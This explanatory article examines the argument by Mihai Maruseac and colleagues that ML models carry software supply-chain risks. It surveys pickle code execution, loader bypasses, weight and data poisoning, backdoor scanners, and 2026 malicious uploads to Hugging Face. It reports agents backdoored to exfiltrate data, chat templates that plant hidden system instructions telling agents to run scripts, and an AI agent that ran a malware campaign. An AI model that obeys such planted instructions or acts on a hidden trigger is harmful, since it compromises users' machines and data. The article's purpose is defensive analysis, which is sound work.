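# Mihai Maruseac's case that machine-learning models face software supply-chain threats

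## The argument that a model is a program

Mihai Maruseac, a software engineer, argues with his co-authors that people should treat a machine-learning model from the internet as they would treat a program from the internet. A model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how it turns an input into an output, and code that does the arithmetic. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from one that somebody else has trained. They download it from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where people upload their models. Maruseac is concerned about everything that can happen to the model before it reaches them.

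Maruseac has a doctorate in differential privacy, a mathematical way to learn from personal data without exposing any one person. At Google, Maruseac created the security team for TensorFlow, a software library for building and running models, then joined Google's Open Source Security Team to work on supply chains for machine learning. Posting as mihaimaruseac on the Scientific Python forum, Maruseac now lists a job at OpenAI, but made this case while at Google.

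### Supply-chain attacks on ordinary software

The software supply chain is the sequence of steps and suppliers through which code, tools and components become a program that someone runs. A developer writes code and combines it with other people's libraries, called dependencies. A build process then turns the combined code into a package. Someone else downloads and runs the package, usually without having met anyone involved.

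*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, including Maruseac, 2024) is the fullest statement of Maruseac's case. It uses two incidents to show how a software supply chain can be compromised. One took place in 2020, when intruders broke into the process that SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, used to produce its updates, and planted a Trojan horse. Customers installed the update as usual, which opened a hidden way into the networks of thousands of companies and the US government.

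Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, and exploiting it required no intruder in the supply chain. One of the library's features, added for innocent reasons, let an outsider run code on a remote machine by typing a short string of text into a web form. Millions of applications and devices contained the library, sometimes as an indirect dependency twelve layers down. Repairs were slow because a fix often had to move up through each layer in turn.

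The SolarWinds attack showed why software owners need to be able to detect tampering. They also need a list of each program's ingredients because, as Log4Shell showed, they can't replace Log4j if they don't know a program contains it.

### How the case took shape

The slogan that models are programs is older than the campaign. In a document included in a November 2019 software package, TensorFlow's developers told users that its models were programs and had to be treated that way for security. Maruseac built TensorFlow's security team, though the document lists no author.

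Google extended the idea to supply chains in an October 2023 post on its Security Blog. The post listed the questions a careful person asks about software beside the same questions about a model: who published it, what code and ingredients went into it, and whether someone could have replaced it since. That same month, Maruseac and his teammate Laurent Simon drew the analogy in a talk at PackagingCon, a software packaging conference.

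In January 2024 Maruseac presented the case to NIST, the US standards institute, with slides in which Google (2024) listed both similarities and differences between AI and ordinary software. The white paper with the SolarWinds and Log4Shell examples followed in April. In October, in *ML Model Signing*, Maruseac (2024) told the Transparency.dev summit that existing signing tools did not suit models, because a model is usually a directory of files in unusual formats, often totalling several hundred gigabytes.

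A suitable tool, Model Signing, reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and Google (2025) explained on its Security Blog why it mattered. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), including Maruseac, published the academic version, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*.

### The argument in steps

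Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Training a model is a build.
2. The data, the training code, the training framework and any pretrained model are the sources and dependencies of that build.
3. The finished model is the package, and it travels through a hub to people who had no part in making it.
4. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model is meant to do.
5. So anyone who uses a model needs to know who made it, how and from what, and whether it has changed since.

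The correspondence, in roughly the form that Meiklejohn and colleagues give it, is simple enough for a table.

| Ordinary software | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training code |
| Dependencies | Datasets, pretrained models, training framework |
| Build | Training |
| Package | Trained model |
| Package registry | Model hub |

The comparison between training and building supports less of the argument than its prominence suggests. Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as any process that turns input artifacts (stored files of any kind) and some settings into output artifacts. Training fits this definition, and they also count cleaning a dataset as a build. The comparison therefore establishes that a model has suppliers and that each of them can do harm, but it doesn't establish whether a model acts like a program once it arrives.

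The argument relies on its fourth premise, not on the comparison, to explain why a user couldn't simply check the model on delivery. If someone could tell a model's purpose from its weights, a record of how it was made would be only a convenience.

The last step also has a gap. In Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), the company's engineers Gabriela Gutierrez and Pedro Nacht concede that signatures and records of origin do not rule out a malicious developer, so someone who knows who made a model still has to decide whether to trust that developer.

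### One model from dataset to application

The white paper gives the example of a model that finds abnormalities in X-rays. One company trains a general image model on a huge collection of pictures. A second team fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of medical scans. A third team builds the fine-tuned model into an application. Google points out that these stages usually belong to different teams and may belong to different companies.

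The process starts with the pictures, which an attacker can poison (alter so that the resulting model misbehaves) at their source or while the company copies them into its own storage. When the pictures are then cleaned and labelled, a human labeller can mislabel them on purpose, or an automatic labeller can mislabel them because of a bug.

In the slides for their paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues list three ways to attack the training code: submit an unauthorised change, break into the repository that holds the code, or get the training to start from a modified copy. The company's own code is built on a framework such as TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX. These frameworks are large and complicated, and a flaw or malicious code in one of them can affect the models trained with it.

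An attacker with access to the training machines can interfere with the run. Long runs save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which training can resume after a crash. Someone who corrupts a checkpoint and then interrupts the job can make training continue from the corrupted copy. The people who rate a language model's answers during training can also attack it by rewarding bad ones.

After training, the company saves the model and may quantize it, rounding the weights to low-precision integers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each step writes a new file, and faulty or malicious code can change the model in the process. Once the file is on a hub, an insider or intruder there can replace it, and anyone who gets into the publisher's account can upload a new version.

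When the medical team downloads the general model, it inherits all of this. For the team, the pretrained model is one more dependency, which somebody may have trained maliciously or altered in transit. The sequence then repeats with the scans. Finally, the application's developers may install the wrong model because of a lookalike name or a mix-up, and so a hospital may end up using a model that nobody has tested for that purpose.

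All of these openings would exist even if a model were only a table of numbers and not a program.

### What "executable" can mean

The statement that models are programs has at least three meanings, and the texts move between them without much warning.

Calling a model a program can mean that the model file runs code when someone opens it. To use a stored model, a computer has to deserialize it, turning the file back into working objects in memory. Some formats allow the file to contain instructions that the computer carries out during this step. Python's built-in format, pickle, is the best-known example. An attacker who exploits it has control before the model makes any predictions.

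It can also mean that the download includes code. A model may come with Python scripts or with a computation graph, which is a stored description of the operations the model performs. In TensorFlow, a graph can read and write files, send data over the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the program that runs it. TensorFlow's developers therefore equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and tell users to do it only in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The white paper defines a model as code paired with weights, so by its definition every model includes code.

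Calling a model a program can also mean that the weights themselves work like a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare a model to bytecode, compact instructions that another program, the interpreter, executes at run time. The same interpreter will behave differently when given different weights.

The conclusions depend on different meanings of "a model is a program". An untrusted model can take over the computer that opens it if the file runs code on loading or if the download includes code. The comparison with bytecode does not establish this. In the slides for NIST, Google rated tampering with a model as severe as tampering with software, citing leaks and remote code execution (an outsider running code on someone else's machine). Remote code execution also requires actual code.

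An attacker can make a model give false answers, or misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses, by changing only its weights. The demand for a signature and a record of origin doesn't depend on calling a model a program, since people also want to know whether somebody has altered a contract, even though a contract doesn't run.

### The objection that weights are only data

Some formats hold only weights and nothing that can run. Safetensors is the usual example, and Google itself describes it as safe from remote code execution. The sceptic says that if developers can simply switch to such a format, a model is data and the comparison with malware fails. PyTorch's *Security Policy* partly supports this objection. It states that models are programs, but it also recommends distributing the weights separately from the Python code, with safetensors as the safest choice, which makes sense only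 if weights alone are less dangerous than a program.

One reply to the objection is that the software that reads the weights can have bugs. PyTorch has a loading mode that accepts only weights, and its developers' policy described this mode as secure to their knowledge. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, January 2026) describes a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a specially made file corrupt memory in that mode and potentially run an attacker's code. The flaw is a good reason to install updates, but it is a weak reply to the objection, because TensorFlow's developers warn that a malicious video file could exploit their software in the same way, and nobody concludes from this that videos are programs.

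An older version of the TensorFlow policy contains a better reply. It describes a graph that does something either harmless or unsafe, depending on one stored value. That value is in the checkpoint with the weights, so whoever supplies the checkpoint chooses the branch without changing any code. The current policy has a similar example, in which a program builds a file path from a stored string and a malicious checkpoint can change which files it reads or writes. Both examples are sound, but they rely on code that was already unsafe and that the data only triggered, and a plain image classifier has no such branch.

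Weights are compared to bytecode, but ordinary bytecode can make the operating system delete a file, whereas weights can change only the numbers a model outputs. The damage depends on what the surrounding application does with those numbers. In the X-ray case, the result is a missed tumour. When a language model's output can trigger other software, a changed output is close to a command. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered weights directly and got outputs in the format of a tool call, the text used to trigger actions in outside software. The experiments did not establish that any software would have acted on those outputs.

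The sceptic is right that a model need not be able to run code on its user's machine, and "models are programs" is too broad if it implies that every model can. The case for signatures and records still holds, because it rests on the claim that nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

### Whether anyone can read the weights

The claim that models are hard to inspect has grown stronger over the years. In October 2023 Google called inspection of a model "insufficient" and compared it to taking an executable apart to look for malware, a laborious task that specialists do carry out. Six months later the white paper described models as harder to inspect than software, because experts can reverse-engineer a binary but can only partly understand a model, by watching how it responds to a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. By April 2025 Google was describing models as "an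 uninspectable collection of weights".

Models can no longer be called "uninspectable". In February 2026, Microsoft published research towards a practical scanner for backdoors in language models whose weights anyone can download. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The scanner relies on three signals of how a trigger phrase disturbs the model's internal workings, and Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it raises few false alarms.

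Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and did not run the suspect model. The method computes a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned model and uses it to rank every token, or word fragment, in the model's vocabulary. Khilar fixed the rule before building new kinds of trigger to test it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger phrase. The method required no sample data and no prior suspicion that a backdoor existed.

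However, backdoors designed to evade the method defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the weights, but not once Khilar combined results from different places, so a defender would have to know where to look. Tanveer, whose toolkit combines several kinds of analysis, concludes that such tools support forensic triage under the tested conditions but cannot certify a model as clean.

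An attacker can also test a model against a published scanner before uploading it. These tools look for triggers, and a model that is subtly wrong about one subject for every user has no trigger to find. The modest wording of 2023 has therefore held up better than the bold wording of 2025. The modest version is enough for Maruseac's argument, because it is worth knowing where a model came from as long as a scan can miss things.

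### Where the comparison breaks down

Chaudhuri and colleagues concede four differences between making software and making models, all of which make a trustworthy record harder to produce.

Programmers keep code under version control, which records every change and lets them undo it. Version control for datasets is immature. People clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving the result a new version number, so two teams can train on different data while believing it is the same.

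Many organisations also have a second programmer review each code change. But training datasets are so large and change so often that reviewing them with confidence after every transformation may be infeasible.

A software build normally follows a script on a dedicated system, but training often involves improvised steps across several systems, on special hardware that is hard to isolate. Defenders can check some software by rebuilding it from the source code and seeing whether the result matches the published package bit for bit. The way models are trained makes this check much harder.

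Finally, repeating a training run costs much more than repeating a software build. To avoid starting over, many training libraries let developers add new data or code during a run, which gives attackers more ways in. The cost also makes it harder to recover from an attack. Owners of software that included Log4j could replace the library, but poisoned data can't be removed from a model's weights as a separate piece, so the owner may have to retrain the model. A record of which models used which data at least limits how many need retraining.

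None of this makes the threat smaller, but it weakens the white paper's assurance that there is no need to reinvent the wheel, since the same paper admits that records of origin become harder to keep where data and training differ from code. On the practical side, Meiklejohn and colleagues write that the most reasonable opposing view is that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast to build on, and that any workable remedy would add too much overhead. They answer that the hubs can start first, without waiting for the training frameworks to settle, and that signing a model adds little overhead.

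## Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

Maruseac and his co-authors argue that an attacker can interfere with a model at almost any point between the training data and the user's computer. Researchers have built working attacks at many of these points. Some take over the computer that loads the model, while others only change the model's output.

### How opening a pickle file runs code

A pickle file looks like stored data, but it is a list of instructions. When Python loads the file, a small interpreter carries them out in order. Suppose someone has saved the date 5 December 2026. The file doesn't contain a finished date. It contains, roughly, these instructions:

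1. Find the item called "date" in Python's calendar library.
2. Set aside the numbers 2026, 12 and 5.
3. Call the item from step 1 with those numbers.
4. Hand the result to the program that opened the file.

The third step is dangerous because the interpreter calls whatever the first step named. If the file names Python's print function and supplies the word "hello", loading the file prints "hello" on the screen. An unrestricted loader will also call Python functions that delete files or start other programs if the file names them.

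The security company Trail of Bits explains in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* that an attacker can add malicious instructions to a legitimate model file. It also notes that the attacker doesn't know what kind of machine the code will run on, and that a sandbox or firewall there may limit what the code can do. Scanners that look for suspicious instructions are less of an obstacle. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built a pickle attack that had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners.

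### Safer formats and settings

Safetensors files load without an interpreter. The file holds arrays of numbers, and loading it copies them into memory, so the file cannot call a function. In *The AI Odyssey*, a 2026 talk, Red Hat engineer Rahul Sharma recommends the format for all new models and notes that it joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026.

Weights alone are not a usable model, because the user also needs code for the architecture, the arrangement of operations that use the weights. Many developers would rather have one file that rebuilds everything, and some frameworks offer this and promise that it is safe.

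Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested two of these promises. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and the other was Skops, a storage format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Both avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The researchers studied the source code and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each product, all of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

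In Keras, the JSON file lists the model's layers by name, and the loader didn't properly check that each name belonged to a layer, so a file could name an ordinary Python function that starts programs. Keras's developers responded by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got around this restriction with a file that used one of Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off. Their third Keras attack needed only a file in an older format, because Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded such files. Two of the Skops flaws arose because the library checked one part of the description and acted on another.

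The developers have since fixed all six. Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their undisguised attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, to test whether the hub's scanners would catch them. The hub labelled three "Unsafe" and never finished scanning a fourth. It labelled the other two, both Skops files, "Safe", although none of its scanners supported that format.

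Such labels matter because people believe them. In a small survey by the same researchers, 44 of 53 practitioners worried about malicious code when a Keras script had safe mode off, and only 8 did when it was on.

JSON can't run, but a loader that turns names in a JSON file into live functions works much like the pickle interpreter. Google's security staff acknowledged this to the researchers: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The six flaws are evidence of this risk in formats that rebuild a complete model, but not in safetensors, which has no functions to rebuild.

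### Flaws in the loading libraries

Even a safe weights file needs software to load it, and for many people that software comes from Hugging Face. Its transformers library, used mostly for text models, and its diffusers library, used for images, video and audio, can download and assemble a model with one command. Some models come with their own Python scripts. Both libraries are supposed to refuse to run these scripts unless the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. In June and July 2026, security companies disclosed several ways to bypass this restriction.

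Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes the flaw in transformers, which involved a model's configuration file, a list of settings such as vocabulary size. The library copied every setting in this file into its own working state, including an internal one that outsiders were never meant to control. That setting selects the code for one part of the model's arithmetic. If its value looked like the name of a repository on the hub, the library downloaded the repository and ran its Python code, so an attacker only had to add one line to the configuration file.

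The attack worked only on computers with the optional kernels package installed. Pluto Security traces the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Hugging Face released the repaired version in March, three months before the disclosure. A separate entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), describes another way to bypass the same setting, in the code that loads the LightGlue model.

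The diffusers library was vulnerable because it checked for custom code at one moment and loaded it at another. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found a file name that the check missed but the loader accepted. They also found a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two downloads, during which an attacker could swap the configuration that the library had just approved. An attacker could not time the swap for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make and undo it to catch a small share of the people downloading the repository. Hugging Face fixed these vulnerabilities in version 0.38.0.

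Safetensors would not have stopped any of these attacks, since the code arrived alongside the weights. Still, these attacks exploited mistakes that Hugging Face could repair, whereas pickle can call functions by design.

### Changes to the model itself

An attacker may target a model's answers rather than the user's computer. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that in 2023 Huynh and Hardouin uploaded PoisonGPT, a language model edited to give misinformation on targeted topics, under a name that resembled a reputable publisher's. The attack needed no malicious code, only altered weights and a user who didn't look closely at the name.

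Sleepy Pickle, which Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2024, combined a weight edit with the pickle mechanism. The file contained an unmodified copy of GPT-2-XL, an old language model, plus a few added instructions. When the file was loaded, these instructions changed a small subset of the weights in memory so that the model would say that drinking bleach cures the flu. They increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. They also checked the computer's time zone before acting, which shows how an attacker could limit an attack to a chosen region.

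Because the edit happened in memory, anyone who examined the stored weights would have found nothing wrong. In another version, the added code left the weights unchanged, recorded what users typed, and returned it all to anyone who entered a secret word.

Altered weights can affect more when the model is an agent, meaning that it can operate other software. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one included a date in 2026 and ended with an extra command that sent data out. The resulting agent gave users the same answer whether or not the date had triggered the backdoor. This is more worrying than a false answer because even a user who reads the reply carefully has no reason to suspect anything.

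An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture, for example by adding a few operations that detect a pattern in the input and override the normal result. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite work by Langford and colleagues (2025) on several ways to introduce such a change, from editing the file that defines the architecture to compromising the training framework. Checking only the weights could miss such a backdoor, since the added operations may be in a different file.

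### Wrappers and metadata

Most people use a model through a wrapper, a script that puts their question into a prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper takes its settings from metadata files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed only the wrapper and the metadata files, not the models.

The researchers hid a short marker in the wrapper and put two fingerprints in the metadata, one of the marker, computed with a secret key, and one of the whole wrapper. Each time the application ran, the wrapper recomputed both. If both matched, it altered the model's answer, in the main experiment by adding a harmless banner. Otherwise, it left the answer unchanged. Someone who inspected only the wrapper or only the metadata would therefore have had trouble seeing what the two did together.

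The researchers tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, and the switch worked correctly every time. In the five most recent models, the altered output reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases. Four defences, including signing that left out the wrapper and metadata, were tried one at a time and reduced this to between 68% and 82%. In a separate test of other harmless changes, adding a disclaimer or extra emphasis always worked, but reordering recommendations worked in only 17% of cases because many answers contained no list to reorder.

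The wrapper acts after the model has answered, so the choice of model hardly matters, and the range of models is less impressive than it sounds. The design also requires the secret key to be on the machine where the wrapper runs, and an attacker who can put it there already has some influence over that machine. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key but would be easier to spot. The experiment does show that a user can receive a clean model inside a malicious application.

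### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't modify a model directly may still be able to contribute to its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that data. For a large model, that would be a huge number of documents, so larger models seemed safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce nonsense after it.

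Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents worked even on the largest models, which were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, and for another, added during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

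The result strengthens the case for treating datasets as dependencies, because a reviewer could easily overlook 250 documents among many millions. It doesn't show that 250 would be enough for the far larger models of 2026, or for behaviour more complicated than gibberish. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, so they did not have to get them past any filters.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

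Maruseac's argument relies on the claim that inspecting a model is not enough. The scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 is a serious test of that claim. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, it caught 36 of 41 poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

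Khilar's method reads only the weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. It then compares these scores with those of several clean fine-tunes of the same original, because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. A user who has only the suspect model can't make these comparisons. Finding the trigger also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

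Model size also limits detection. Khilar quotes the TrojAI research programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Fixed phrases are easier to detect than other triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to fragments scattered across a conversation, and one that is activated by fine-tuning the model. Some methods get close to a trigger without finding it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the top suggestions for one model were phrases about being deployed, which were close to the real trigger but did not activate the backdoor.

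Cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko, whom Khilar cites, argues that poisoning the training data gives an attacker less freedom, because an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor that training can install. If Kaneko is right, inspection is more promising against outsiders who tamper with a dataset than against a dishonest publisher.

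The new detectors make a scan worth running, especially on a small or medium-sized language model that may contain a fixed trigger phrase. But Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 poisoned models, so the claim that inspection is not enough still holds.

### How often such attacks happen

A demonstration proves that an attack is possible under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show how many people have tried the attack on a real victim. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official record of the flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loading, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment only three days after the flaw became public, and it wouldn't include an attack that nobody noticed.

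Download counts don't settle the question either. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions over 27 weeks. The kernels package, which the attack requires, had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither figure identifies any confirmed victims. Pluto Security's article opens with a hypothetical example of an engineer who loses her company's cloud credentials to a malicious model.

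## Attacks found on model hubs and in training pipelines

Criminals have repeatedly uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, and at least one of them has made money from it. There is much less evidence that people alter models after honest publishers release them, which is another threat Maruseac's argument relies on.

### The incidents that Maruseac and his co-authors cited

When Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attackers were already exploiting the model supply chain, they cited incidents from the three previous years.

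In February 2024 the security company JFrog scanned Hugging Face and flagged about a hundred models as dangerous. About 95% were PyTorch models, which people often store as pickle files that can run code when loaded. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of the flagged models opened a connection through which an outsider could, in theory, control the user's computer. JFrog accepted that other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models, so some may not have been attacks.

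In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token is like a password that a program uses, and an attacker who holds one may be able to upload a malicious model under its owner's name. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so the damage could spread widely. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite no case of anyone using these tokens to alter a model.

An attacker without a stolen token can still open an account whose name resembles a reputable organisation's, or give a model a famous name such as Llama. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 report of such lookalike accounts on Hugging Face.

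Two of the incidents happened earlier in the supply chain. In 2022 an attacker compromised a dependency of PyTorch, an ordinary software attack whose victims were people who build or run models. In October 2024 the press reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues count this as a documented compromise of a real training process, but they do not mention any altered model reaching the public as a result.

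### Malicious uploads in 2026

The campaigns of 2026 were larger than these, and security companies described them in more detail.

On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the impostor had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. The repository also included a script that installed a data-stealing program on Windows computers. It topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer and The Hacker News both suspect that somebody inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar script.

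In September someone began uploading fake versions of Qwen2, a family of Chinese language models. The uploads were presented as small test models and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that Pluto Security traced 31 repositories to seven accounts. The malicious code ran only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code, which lets a model's own Python scripts run. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptominer, a program that uses someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency.

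The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, and Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the most popular one. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. This is the best evidence in the 2026 record that a malicious model reached working machines.

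On 24 November JFrog reported a malware campaign run by an AI agent, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent, directed by an unidentified person, published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it and allowed the model's code to run. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and leaked its keys. Five hours later the same account published a second fake, which Hugging Face's scanners did not flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

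Two days later Düzgün, a researcher who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. They came from two accounts, each running a separate campaign. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text given to the model. Both accounts used the template to add instructions that the user never saw.

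Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, also carried a Windows trojan that gives an outsider control of the computer. The hidden instructions made the models open every answer with a command, and the trojan started only if the user ran that command, not when the model was loaded. The other three models targeted AI agents. Their templates contained a false system instruction to download and run a script. This attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands.

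Mir2k had uploaded its two models with harmless templates and replaced the templates days later, so anyone who reviewed them on the first day would have found nothing wrong. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release.

Some malware on Hugging Face has little to do with models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, describes a campaign against people looking for game cheats. Such a campaign needs a well-known website to host its pages and can work without anyone downloading a model.

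### What "one in 45,000" measures

The Malspark scan is unusual because it covered a whole hub, so a rate can be calculated, though it depends on which repositories are counted. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories. Five of these were malicious, or about 1 in 45,000. Among all repositories on the hub, the rate is about 1 in 655,000.

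Düzgün was looking for particular tricks, so neither figure is an infection rate for models in general. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that Düzgün examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün's scanning tool also checks for data hidden after the weights. These checks can't detect a backdoor in the weights themselves, since a backdoored model can have an ordinary template and no hidden data. They would also miss a model that gives subtly false answers.

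The scan also covered a single day, and by then Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories from the AI-run campaign and the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models. A hub that removes malware quickly will look clean in such a scan, even if many people downloaded the malware first.

A rate per repository also doesn't measure a particular user's risk, because people download some models millions of times and others hardly ever. The publishers of all five malicious models advertised them as versions without the usual restrictions, so someone who searches for "uncensored" models is more exposed than someone who follows a link from a developer's official site.

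The download figure is no better as a count of victims, although Düzgün's headline uses it as one. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out that Düzgün's own text contradicts the headline, because a download is not a person, and that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Most people who downloaded the files may never have run the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the instructions to run it.

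Faisal is also wrong to call 2,428 an upper bound on the number of users affected, because by Faisal's own account the total had reached 2,807 by 28 November. A copy of one of the models was still available the next day on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where Cornelißen saw 173 downloads.

Other estimates of prevalence are thousands of times higher. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models. The share may be nearer 4%, because other researchers describe the four million as the number of scans, which covered 1.4 million repositories.

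These estimates differ from Malspark's mainly because they count different things. Protect AI flags files that could be dangerous, including files from honest publishers who use a risky format, whereas Düzgün counted models built to do harm.

### How flagged models spread

A dangerous model on a hub does harm only when someone uses it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, a study from October, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced where such models are used. They started with the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026 because of unsafe files, backdoors in the architecture or risky operations. They searched public GitHub code for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find applications and fine-tuned models based on it.

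| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The researchers regard these numbers as a lower bound, because their search misses models named in settings files and some other places. But the list also includes models that nobody designed to be malicious. The most mentioned flagged model is a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for its automated tests. The one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an official model from Ultralytics.

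To see what developers do with flagged models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, looking for recurring patterns in the code around each model's name. None of these patterns included a check of the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) or of the model's origin. Where the code had an "if" statement before the loading step, it typically chose which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the machine.

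The researchers judged that 553 of the 554 loading steps they examined would expose a user to the specific problem that Protect AI had flagged. In 48 cases the developer had turned on trust_remote_code. In 261 others the code omitted or disabled a protection that the library offers.

That last number probably overstates the danger to developers with a recent version of PyTorch. Nguyen and colleagues treat a PyTorch loading command as unsafe if the developer did not ask for the weights-only mode, but PyTorch has used this mode by default since version 2.6. According to ThreatRoundup, the mode blocks the pickle files in the AI-run campaign. Nguyen and colleagues also read the code without running it, and they acknowledge that not every case is exploitable.

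The study shows that a warning on a model's page often fails to keep the model out of other people's software. It also suggests that an attacker who got a malicious model into common use would face few later checks, though it does not count attacks.

### Tampering with an honest publisher's model

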